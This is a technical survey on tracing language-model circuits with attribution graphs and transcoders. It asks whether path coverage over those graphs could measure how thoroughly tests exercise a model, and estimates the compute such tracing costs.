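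Graphs also contain only active features, although a feature can matter by staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for well-known names suppress these refusal features. When it answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph. Similarly, a record of the statements that ran in a program doesn't show which condition kept the others from running. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", but this requires guessing what to look for.

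Attribution graphs can also be less informative for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled letters and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace the refusal to anything in the request. Transcoders work best on text like their training data, but the inputs testers most need to understand are often unlike that data.

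### Global weights

An attribution graph belongs to one prompt. The transcoder's own weights are the same for every prompt, and they give each pair of features a fixed connection strength, called a virtual weight:

V_st = ⟨Σ W_dec,s^ℓ, W_enc,t⟩, summed over the layers from s up to the one before t

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. This product is the connection strength from the edge formula, restricted to the direct route along the residual stream. Multiplying it by the activation of s gives that route's contribution to the edge on any prompt. Such weights could in principle map all the effects the features can have on one another.

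Interference makes the map hard to read. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active at the same time. Some of these connections may matter on rarer text, but the model could never use most of the connections in the map.

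One remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often the features are active together:

TWERA = V_st × E[a_t a_s] / E[a_t]

TWERA is short for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is the average over many tokens. Suppose t has an activation of 1 on two of ten tokens, and s has an activation of 3 on one of those two. Then E[a_t a_s] is 0.3 and E[a_t] is 0.2, so a virtual weight of 0.4 is multiplied by 0.3/0.2 and becomes 0.6. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0.

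The corrected weights connected one example feature, which promotes the names of games, to many more related features than the raw weights did. But TWERA also raises many tiny virtual weights to the top of the list because the features they connect often occur together. It also handles suppression badly. If s always prevents t from activating, the two are never active together, so TWERA gives a strong negative connection a score of 0.

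Restricting the task works better. For sums of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the remaining connections made sense, such as those from a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" to features for sums ending in 5. Few tasks have inputs that can all be listed, however. Virtual weights also leave out everything that passes through attention heads, even when the attention patterns are held fixed.

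### Other ways to find circuits

Earlier methods look for the circuit behind a whole task instead of the graph for one prompt. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, treats attention heads and MLP blocks as components and tests the connections between them. It starts with the full network and works backwards from the output, patching each connection with its value from a second prompt. If the output hardly changes, it deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

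ACDC tests each connection in the original model, so there are no transcoders or error nodes, but the components are large and each test takes a forward pass. The circuit it finds for a behaviour can also depend on the order of the tests. When either of two components is enough by itself, ACDC deletes whichever connection it tests first and keeps the other.

Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits out of features from sparse autoencoders. They use gradients to estimate each feature's effect over a set of prompts, and keep the features whose effects exceed a threshold. These circuits also need error nodes, which aren't interpretable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable features aren't enough on their own.

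Learned features may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits made of ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, replaced the others with their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, then

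faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit scores 1. A second measure applies the same formula with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. It is also called completeness, but here the ideal value is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the task. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb form, and about 200 gave nearly ideal values on both measures. A neuron at two token positions counts as two components.

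Two changes made such small circuits possible. First, Arora and colleagues built circuits from the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the MLP blocks, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. This change made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the team ranked the neurons with relevance patching instead of the integrated gradients used in earlier work. With both changes, the neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

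Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features. They set all weakly active neurons to zero, then judged how well the rest could be interpreted and how much of the model's computation they captured on varied text. Arora and colleagues instead measured how few neurons are needed for a task built from four sentence templates. Using neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues also recovered a version of the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin in the neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama model. But their ranking also holds attention patterns fixed, so it too can miss neurons that matter only by changing where the model attends.

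### Features just below the cutoff

An attribution graph includes only active features, and whether a feature is active can depend on a very small difference between scores. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that give every feature a score, keep the k highest positive scores as activations, and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by just 0.2, to 2.8, that feature's activation drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third feature's rises from 0 to 2.9.

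Li measured how often this happens in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two small language models, using five public pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers. Most of the autoencoders kept 16 of 32,768 features per token. At each of 512 positions, Li zeroed each active feature in the first layer, one at a time, and recorded the features in the next layer. Between 74% and 89% of these ablations changed which features were active in the next layer. When they did, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the total change, measured by squared activations.

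An ordinary attribution graph misses these jumps because it keeps the original list of active features. Li compared it with a "margin graph", which predicts the new score of every feature and then selects the top k again. An error of 0 means a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median error was 0.739 for the ordinary graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. When the intervention reduced an activation by only 10%, the errors were 0.017 and 0.010, because few features crossed the cutoff.

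The margin graph predicted the features better than the ordinary graph did, but it predicted the model's behaviour worse. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured how well they reproduced the intervention's effect on subject–verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no effect. When one feature replaces another, the autoencoder's reconstruction changes by more than the model's real activations do. The reconstruction error normally cancels the excess, but the insertion left out that cancelling change. Much of the turnover at the cutoff therefore comes from the autoencoder and has little effect on what the model does.

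The cutoff also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li trained autoencoders from several random starting points and expressed one run's features as combinations of another's. This recovered 85% of a graph when the combinations could include all of the second run's features, but only 47% when they were limited to its active ones. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% made up 11%. Two runs can therefore represent nearly the same connections and still have different active features.

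These experiments used pairs of layers in small models, not full graphs from cross-layer transcoders. The problem depends on the activation rule: with plain ReLU, where activations rise continuously from zero, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which makes a feature jump from zero to its threshold, so their graphs could have the same weakness. Li did not measure how large it is in those graphs. Recording each feature's distance from its threshold, as well as whether it is active, would show which parts of a graph a slight change in the prompt could add or remove.

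## Defining path coverage on attribution graphs

Path coverage on attribution graphs would score a test suite by the routes its prompts take through a language model's features. Searches of arXiv in October 2026 found no published criterion of this kind, though one may exist elsewhere. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* reports that even the older neuron coverage criteria remain largely unexplored on language models.

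Two papers have measured coverage of features, the simplest items to count. *Less is Enough* (2026), on generating varied data, defines coverage over the features relevant to a task and records which ones the generated data activates. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) used five sparse autoencoders from two models to measure the share of all features that a growing set of prompts activated at least once. Several autoencoders for the first layer passed 99% with 8,000 to 16,000 prompts (the paper gives both figures), while those for deeper layers stayed lower. Both papers count a feature as covered as soon as it activates, so they share the main weakness of neuron coverage.

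Testers could also count influential features, edges, paths, groups of features or clusters of whole graphs. Published tools provide the components needed for each count, but nobody appears to have tested any of these counts as a coverage criterion.

### Items and how to match them

A coverage score needs a rule for deciding when two prompts exercise the same item. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), which tested neuron criteria, requires a criterion to recognise redundant tests, such as the same question reworded. This is difficult on attribution graphs because each feature node belongs to a token position, and prompts differ in length and wording.

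| Item | How to match it across prompts | What the match ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Influential feature | Layer and number in the dictionary | Connections between features |
| Edge | The two features it connects | Which edges occurred together |
| Whole path | Every feature on it, in order | How several paths combine |
| Path between groups of features | The names or typical responses of the groups | Differences within a group, and features in no group |
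| Cluster of graphs | Similarity to earlier graphs | Which part of the graph was new |

The simplest way to handle prompt length is to ignore token positions and sum each feature's influence over all the tokens where it is active. But "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" may then produce nearly the same coverage items, even though a test of grammar needs to exercise the difference between them. Testers could instead align tokens by role, such as subject and object, but only for prompts that fit a template.

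Wording is harder to handle, because a reworded question may activate a different feature with nearly the same meaning. A feature's number also identifies it only within one dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and looked for one-to-one matches between their features. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features were strictly matched with 5 million training tokens and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to its best level with much less data, so an accurate dictionary can still have unstable features. If transcoders behave the same way, testers who retrain one would have to rebuild the list of items and rescore the suite.

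Edge coverage adds information about connections but, like branch coverage of programs, can miss untested combinations of them. Suppose one prompt takes the route A→B→D and another takes C→B→E. Together they cover all four edges, but neither follows A→B→E or C→B→D.

Whole paths close this gap, but rewording a prompt can easily change them. If each of the five features on a path has an independent 80% chance of being preserved, the whole path is preserved about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). In the other two-thirds of cases, a redundant test would appear to cover something new.

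### Counting and ranking paths

The number of paths in a graph grows much faster than the number of edges. Suppose a graph has 10 layers of 20 active features, and every feature connects to all 20 in the next layer. It has 200 nodes and 9 × 20 × 20 = 3,600 edges, but 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, paths from the first layer to the last. If each feature keeps only its 3 strongest outgoing edges, 540 edges remain, and the number of paths falls to 20 × 3⁹ = 393,660.

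Connections between features in a transformer can also skip layers. If every feature in the example connects to all features in all later layers, the graph has 18,000 edges and about 1.5 × 10¹³ paths from the first layer to the last.

Counting paths doesn't require listing them. Each feature in the first layer starts with a count of 1, and the count for any later feature v is the sum of the counts of the features that feed into it:

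N(v) = Σ N(u), summed over all edges u→v

In the layered example, each node's path count is 20 in the second layer, 400 in the third and 20⁹ in the tenth. Adding up the counts in the tenth layer gives 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion paths. The calculation takes one addition per edge, about 3,600 in total, and doesn't require listing the paths.

For coverage, testers need the few paths that carry most of the influence. One way to measure a path's strength is to multiply its edges' shares of the input to their targets, which also determine a feature's total influence:

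strength(path) = share(edge 1) × share(edge 2) × …

Suppose a simplified graph for the prompt about the state containing Dallas has these shares:

| Target | Sources and their shares |
|---|---|
| Output "Austin" | "Say Austin" 0.7, Dallas 0.3 |
| "Say Austin" | Texas 0.6, "say a capital" 0.4 |
| Texas | Dallas 1 |
| "Say a capital" | The token "capital" 1 |
| Dallas | The token "Dallas" 1 |

The route through Dallas, Texas and "say Austin" has a strength of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The direct route from Dallas to the output has a strength of 0.30, and the route that starts at the token "capital" has a strength of 0.28. The three strengths add up to 1.

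The strengths of all complete paths to one output add up to 1, so at most 1/τ paths can have a strength of τ or more. A threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 paths, however many the graph contains. To find them, a program can work backwards from the output and abandon a route as soon as its strength falls below the threshold, since further steps can only lower it. Some of these paths begin at error nodes, and testers would have to exclude those paths or count them separately.

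A fixed threshold favours short paths. If the strongest source of every node supplies half of its input, a path through these sources has a strength of 0.25 after two steps but only 0.002 after nine. A transcoder that produces shorter or longer paths would therefore change which paths count. In the fully connected example, if all edges into a feature have equal shares, no path to a given last-layer feature has a strength above 20⁻⁹, so even a very low threshold would leave no paths to cover.

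Testers could instead keep the ten strongest paths for each prompt. A program can find them by storing the ten strongest partial paths to each node and extending them to the next node. Every prompt contributes the same number of paths, but the ten might carry 90% of the influence on some prompts and 1% on others. Testers should therefore report the share of influence the counted paths carry alongside the score.

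Shares have no sign, so testers would also need to multiply the signs of the original edges along a path to tell whether the path supports or opposes the output.

### Groups of features and clusters of graphs

Grouping similar features before counting would make paths less sensitive to wording. If several features respond to Texas, a path through any of them would count as a path through the Texas group. Birardi and Paulo automatically sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in Gemma-2-2B's graph for the Dallas prompt into eight groups, few enough that a person could read all the paths.

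The grouping leaves 724 features, or 61%, outside every group. In the grouped graph, 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer runs through grouped features alone. In a published graph of the same prompt, where people had sorted 21 features into five groups by hand, the share was 30%. A criterion based on the automatic groups would therefore miss nearly half of the influence, and one based on the hand-made groups would miss 70%.

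The groups also work better on some subjects than on others. Birardi and Paulo tested their swaps on four subjects, choosing the best combination of groups for each pair. The swaps changed the answer as intended on 77.8% of pairs for books, 72.8% for state capitals, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. Random features succeeded on at most 7.6%. For painters, a path between groups may be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

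Different grouping methods would produce different items to cover. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by what influences them and what they influence, and uses 64 groups for a set of prompts about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives a language model the 50 most influential features for a prompt and tells it never to create groups for grammatical patterns. Leaving out these groups makes graphs easier to read, but a coverage criterion based on the remaining groups could not show whether tests had exercised subject–verb agreement.

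Testers must also decide how general the groups should be. "Dallas, Texas, Austin" and "Oakland, California, Sacramento" are two paths if each group stands for a particular place, but one path if the groups stand for city, state and capital. Specific groups require a test for every state, while general groups require only one test.

Clustering whole graphs removes the need to match individual features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++. For every attention head in the circuit, ACC++ splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components and removes the most important ones until the head no longer attends strongly to the chosen token. The removed contributions become the edges. This explains why heads attend where they do, which ordinary attribution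 graphs leave out, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce its contribution.

Franco and colleagues use the overlap formula that NPC applies to neurons to compare the edges of two circuits, then merge similar circuits into clusters step by step. A coverage criterion could count the clusters that a test suite reaches, but the number of clusters depends on where the merging stops. Some individual edges can still have readable labels, since by the researchers' test, a short phrase could describe 63% of the signals on these edges in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

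In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) score every connection between the model's attention heads and MLP blocks for each prompt, keep the smallest set that holds 99% of the total score, reduce the resulting list to 20 numbers and cluster the prompts with k-means. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, this produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. Within a single task, the clusters separated prompts well where the evidence for different mechanisms was strongest, but in other cases they were not consistently more informative than random groups.

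Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a coverage criterion would have to do for every test. Choosing the nearest cluster would assign every prompt, even one that resembles none of the clusters. With a maximum distance, like the one TensorFuzz uses for image classifiers, unusual prompts could start new clusters, but the total number of clusters would then be unknown.

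### The missing denominator

A coverage score divides the number of items the tests reached by the total number they could have reached. For a program, the control flow graph provides that total before any test runs. An attribution graph exists only for a prompt that someone has already tried, so a collection of graphs lists the paths the tests took but not the ones they missed.

For individual features, coverage has a known denominator because the transcoder's dictionary lists them all. The public dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that Birardi and Paulo used has about 2.5 million features over 26 layers. Tests may never reach 100% coverage, because some features may respond only to very rare text or to nothing at all.

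The transcoder's global weights give a list of possible edges before any prompt runs. If the 2.5 million features are spread evenly over the layers, about 3 trillion pairs have one feature in an earlier layer than the other. A test suite that exercised 10 million different edges would cover about 0.0003% of these pairs. This denominator is far too large because interference adds many connections that the model never uses, and it is incomplete because it omits routes through attention heads.

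Testers could shorten the list by keeping only pairs of features that are active together on a large body of ordinary text. The score would then be the share of these pairs that the test suite also exercises. NPC similarly uses training images as its reference. But the list would omit any pair that the reference text never exercises, so it would be most likely to miss the rare behaviours that testers most want to find.

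A narrow task makes the list more manageable. For sums of two numbers below 100, testers could run all 10,000 prompts and record every edge, which would give an exact denominator for that set. But they would have little need for coverage, because they could also check every answer.

### Estimating how many items remain

Another approach is to estimate how many items the tests have missed. The problem also arises in fuzzing, where testers run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs without knowing how many behaviours remain undiscovered. The Good–Turing estimator uses the items that have appeared only once. If Q₁ is the number of items that appeared in exactly one of n prompts, then

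expected new items in the next prompt ≈ Q₁ / n

Suppose 1,200 paths each appeared in exactly one of 10,000 prompts. The next prompt should add about 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.12 new paths, or roughly one for every eight prompts.

If any one of the 10,000 prompts had come last, it would have added only the paths that appear in no other prompt. In total, 1,200 paths appear in exactly one prompt, so the average prompt would have added 0.12 new paths. Another 1,000 prompts would add somewhat fewer than 120, because new paths become rarer as testing continues.

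The number of paths that appeared in exactly two prompts, Q₂, gives a rough lower bound on how many are still unseen:

unseen items ≥ Q₁² / (2 × Q₂), approximately

If Q₂ is 400, at least about 1,800 paths remain unreached. A suite that has reached 30,000 paths would have covered at most 30,000 / 31,800, or about 94%. The true share could be much lower, because there could be many extremely rare paths that almost never appear in the sample.

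Unusual prompts can distort both figures. If a single prompt in Finnish contributed 600 of the 1,200 paths, the other prompts added only 0.06 each on average. Features with activations close to their threshold also create paths that appear once and disappear after a trivial change of wording. These paths would raise the estimate without representing anything worth testing.

The estimator assumes that every prompt, including the next one, is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. Randomly chosen prompts from a model's users might roughly meet this assumption over a short period. Guided search breaks it by choosing each prompt based on earlier results. For example, a search might make ten small variations of every prompt that reaches a new path. Most new paths then appear in several nearly identical prompts instead of one. This lowers Q₁ and makes it look as if little remains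 to be found, even if the search has explored only a small part of the model.

Testers can use guided search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate the remaining failures. The estimate would apply only to ordinary use during the sampling period, not to attacks, because attackers deliberately choose prompts that are unlike ordinary ones.

### Whether items recur from prompt to prompt

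Path coverage works only if items recur often enough to be recognised but differ between tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties in May 2026. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name prompts like the one about Tom and Anna, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B.

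For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit in the model with an attribution method and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit, C_i. The task's circuit, S, consists of the units that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

The specificity gap is the average extra accuracy, in percentage points, that a task loses from ablating its own circuit rather than another task's. The table gives results first for a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, then for relevance patching.

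| Units | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Large components recur on almost every prompt but do little to distinguish tasks. A criterion that counted them would approach its maximum after a few prompts, and a test suite of only arithmetic problems might score nearly as well as one that also contained science questions. Neurons distinguish tasks much better, but few recur on most prompts of the same task.

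Prompts can share neurons even when reuse is low. A neuron that appears for 30% of the prompts counts as not reused because it falls short of half, yet a tester would soon find it again. The study therefore doesn't show how fast the number of new items would fall as a test suite grows, which a tester would have to plot directly.

Sparse features, the units of attribution graphs, behaved more like neurons than like large components. Li and Subramani tested them only on Gemma-2-2B, with an autoencoder for each of its 26 layers. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons in the same model, while large components reached 91% to 100% on every task. Much of the features' advantage over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. A dictionary four times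 as large did not improve reuse on the three tasks where they tried it.

In Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half of the name prompts, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A criterion restricted to stable features would therefore cover the template features but leave out the ones that select the name.

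These results favour groups of features over individual ones, since a group can recur even when its members change. But nobody has yet run the same measurements on groups, or on cross-layer transcoder features and the paths between them.

### Different mechanisms for the same answer

The best argument for circuit-based coverage is that a model can reach the same kind of answer in different ways, which you can't tell from correct outputs alone. For example, given "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", GPT-2 small should answer with the second name, Kelly. Franco and colleagues found that four attention heads mark this name with a signal they describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and a later head copies the marked name to the output.

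If the sentence repeats the second name, as in "Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", this signal cannot identify the answer, which is the first name. The same later head instead uses more general signals about repeated structures. A model could score perfectly on a test suite whose sentences all repeat the first name, and the second mechanism would remain untested. The circuits formed two clearly separated clusters that matched the order of the names, so a criterion that counted clusters would reveal the gap.

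A tester might have thought of reversing the names without looking inside the model, but would find it harder to guess which variations matter for a particular model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the same prompts formed more small clusters, which followed the exact wording instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for prompts in four languages clustered first by sentence structure and then by language. Heads that worked on several languages often received different signals in each, so tests in English would not exercise some of the Spanish signals.

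Rai and colleagues tested for different mechanisms more systematically. They wrote 32 variations of four tasks, found a circuit for each from 600 prompts, and checked whether it also reproduced the model's behaviour on another variation of the same task. Of the 136 pairs they compared across three models, each circuit worked on the other's prompts in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

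One of these tasks lists objects and their boxes, then asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions, close to the ideal of 1, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A tester who asks only about the first object would exercise only part of what the model uses to answer questions about the eighth.

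Such differences can disappear when researchers build one circuit for a whole dataset. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts from the boxes task and found a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B whose faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit built for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the mixed circuit combined two mechanisms. A coverage criterion should therefore take its items from individual prompts, before any averaging.

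### Different circuits for the same mechanism

A new circuit may implement the same mechanism as an earlier one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D" and later "A B C", and should continue with D. The study used common words in some prompts and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with ACDC. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but each worked broadly on the other's prompts. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

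If testers counted each of these circuits as a separate item, coverage would rise even though the tests exercised no new computation. The method did detect real differences in small transformers trained to follow two different rules. Repeating the extraction on words from the same group also produced different circuits, which can happen when ACDC has to choose between interchangeable connections.

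In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. In GPT-2 they found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every name prompt right with all other connections set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either. A criterion that required covering only one of these circuits would ignore more than a thousand connections that can do the same job.

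These findings apply less directly to attribution graphs. For a given transcoder and prompt, the edge weights are computed deterministically, so repeating the calculation gives the same graph. However, training the transcoder involves randomness, and the graph also depends on the pruning thresholds researchers choose.

Measuring overlap doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap between two circuits was 0.54 when each worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did, so an overlap score could hardly distinguish the first two cases.

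A functional test would be more reliable. When a prompt produces a graph that looks new, testers could ablate every connection outside an earlier circuit and check whether the model still gives the same answer. If it does, the prompt needs no new item. This would merge circuits that differ only in appearance, but every comparison requires running the model again, and a very large circuit might pass on almost any prompt. Limiting all circuits to the same size would reduce that risk.

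### Covered paths that still fail

A path shows which features contributed to an answer, but not whether they contributed enough to determine it. Suppose that on one prompt, a path through a Texas feature adds 3 to the score for Austin and a competing path adds 2.5 to the score for Houston, so the model correctly answers Austin. On a second prompt, the same two paths add 3 and 3.5, so the model answers Houston. Both prompts cover the same paths, so path coverage gives a tester who has run only the first no reason to run the second. Path coverage for programs has the same problem when two inputs follow one path but only one triggers a bug.

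General items make such failures more likely. Birardi and Paulo could rarely steer Gemma-2-2B towards the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska. They suggest that, even without intervention, the model gives these capitals a low probability and often does not predict them. If the model uses the same route from city to state to capital for every state, the Dallas prompt covers that route completely, and adding the Nevada and Maine prompts that the model gets wrong would not change the score.

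## What circuit-based coverage costs to compute

Path coverage needs an attribution graph for every test, and tracing one graph can take thousands of passes through the model. Testers also have to train or download a transcoder for each model, then store and compare the graphs.

### Passes per prompt

A rough budget shows how the methods compare. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and each prompt has 50 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token, one multiplication and one addition:

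2 × (2 × 10^9) × 50 = 2 × 10^11 operations

A backward pass that computes gradients for the activations, but not for the weights, takes about the same amount of computation. We assume a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

| Method | Passes per prompt | Operations per prompt | GPU time for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 1 forward | 2 × 10^11 | 50 seconds |
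| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 4 × 10^11 | 100 seconds |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 6 × 10^11 | 2.5 minutes |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | 4 × 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| Attribution graph, 5,000 nodes traced | 1 forward, 5,000 backward | 10^15 | 69 hours |
| ACDC, 30,000 connections tested | About 30,000 forward | 6 × 10^15 | 417 hours |

An attribution graph takes much more compute than LRP because each backward pass starts at one node and gives only the edges into that node. Testing the same edges one at a time would take far longer. If any of the 5,000 nodes can feed into any later one, there are about 12.5 million possible edges, and running a forward pass for each would take 1.7 hours per prompt instead of 2.5 seconds.

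The 100,000 graphs would cost about $200 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. Tracing every test is therefore affordable for a small model and short prompts.

The real number of operations may be lower. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open library for building these graphs. The library stops each backward pass at the outputs of earlier MLP blocks, so the pass skips the MLP weights, which make up most of a typical model's parameters. A pass that starts at a feature in an early layer also goes through few layers.

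However, a single pass over 50 tokens is too small to use a modern GPU fully, so the actual speed can fall well below the assumed rate. The library therefore traces nodes in batches, with a default size of 256 according to the PyPI download page for one version, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. At that size, 5,000 nodes take 20 batches.

### Measured times and memory

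Most published running times are longer than the budget's 2.5 seconds per graph. The shortest for a large model is from *ADAG*, which traces circuits of ordinary neurons. It processed 10,000 arithmetic prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in about six hours on four H100s, or 8.6 GPU-seconds per prompt. The budget's estimate for a model of that size is 10 seconds, which is the right order of magnitude, although the number of nodes and the prompt lengths may differ between the two.

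ACC++, the method that Franco and colleagues use to trace attention heads, took about a minute per prompt on Gemma-2 2B. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports 14 to 24 minutes on an L4, a much slower GPU, for a longer process that builds a graph, records activations on related prompts, groups the features and extracts a smaller graph. The last column of the table multiplies each time by 100,000.

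| Method | Hardware | Time per prompt | Time for 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits, 8B model | H100 | 8.6 seconds | 240 GPU-hours |
| ACC++, 2B model | A100 | About 1 minute | 1,700 GPU-hours |
| ACC++, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M | 28-core CPU node | 5–10 seconds | 140–280 node-hours |
| Graph with automatic grouping | L4 | 14–24 minutes | 23,000–40,000 GPU-hours |

The compute required varies so widely that testers should time their own setup on a few dozen prompts before planning a large run. Grouping features may take more compute than tracing them.

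Memory is a smaller obstacle. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. To save memory, they keep the transcoder's output weights on disk and load them when needed, which takes time. Their library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, and PyPI now lists open transcoders for versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters.

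### Training a transcoder and labelling its features

Training a transcoder for one layer of a small model takes little compute. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that a training run on an A100 took about half an hour for GPT-2 small and 3.5 hours for Pythia-1.4B. At one run per layer, that makes about 6 GPU-hours for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and 84 for the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B. Finding good training settings can take more compute than the final runs. The researchers tried about 200 runs on GPT-2 small, or roughly 100 GPU-hours, before training the transcoders they used.

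Cross-layer transcoders are much larger because each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and its internal vectors have 2,304 entries. A feature has one input vector and an average of 13.5 output vectors, which together contain about 33,400 weights. The public transcoder with 2.5 million features therefore has about 84 billion weights, more than 30 times as many as the model itself.

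Training on a billion tokens, at six operations per weight per token, would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, or 350 GPU-hours at the assumed speed. Tracing 500,000 prompts would take as much compute. A training program that skips the output weights of inactive features could need far less. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 12 times as many features, but Anthropic has not published the model's dimensions, so outsiders cannot estimate the compute needed to train the transcoder in the same way.

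Testers who use an open model can download a transcoder instead of training one. Developers who test a new version of their own model every week would have to retrain the transcoder each time, or at least check that its reconstruction error has not risen, because each update changes the activations the transcoder learned to reproduce.

Labelling the items also takes compute, but it only has to be done once. Franco and colleagues used two language models to describe about 51,000 signals between components and judge the descriptions. This took about five days on four GPUs, or 34 GPU-seconds per signal. At that rate, labelling all 2.5 million features in the public transcoder would take over 23,000 GPU-hours, so testers would do better to label only the features that appear in their graphs.

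### Storing and comparing graphs

A graph with 5,000 nodes can be stored as a table of 25 million numbers, which takes 100 MB at four bytes each. A collection of 100,000 such graphs would take 10 TB. Half of each table is empty because edges only run forward. Pruning the graphs as Ameisen and colleagues do, keeping a five-hundredth of the edges, leaves about 25,000 edges per graph. Storing the two ends and the weight of each edge then takes 0.3 MB per graph, or 30 GB for the collection.

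Counting edges is then quick, because a program only looks up each edge in a list of those already covered. The 100,000 graphs, with 25,000 edges each, need 2.5 billion lookups. Clustering whole graphs takes longer because it may require comparing every pair. There are 5 billion pairs, and each comparison takes about 50,000 steps. A processor core that performs a billion steps a second would need 69 hours, though the work is easy to divide among many cores.

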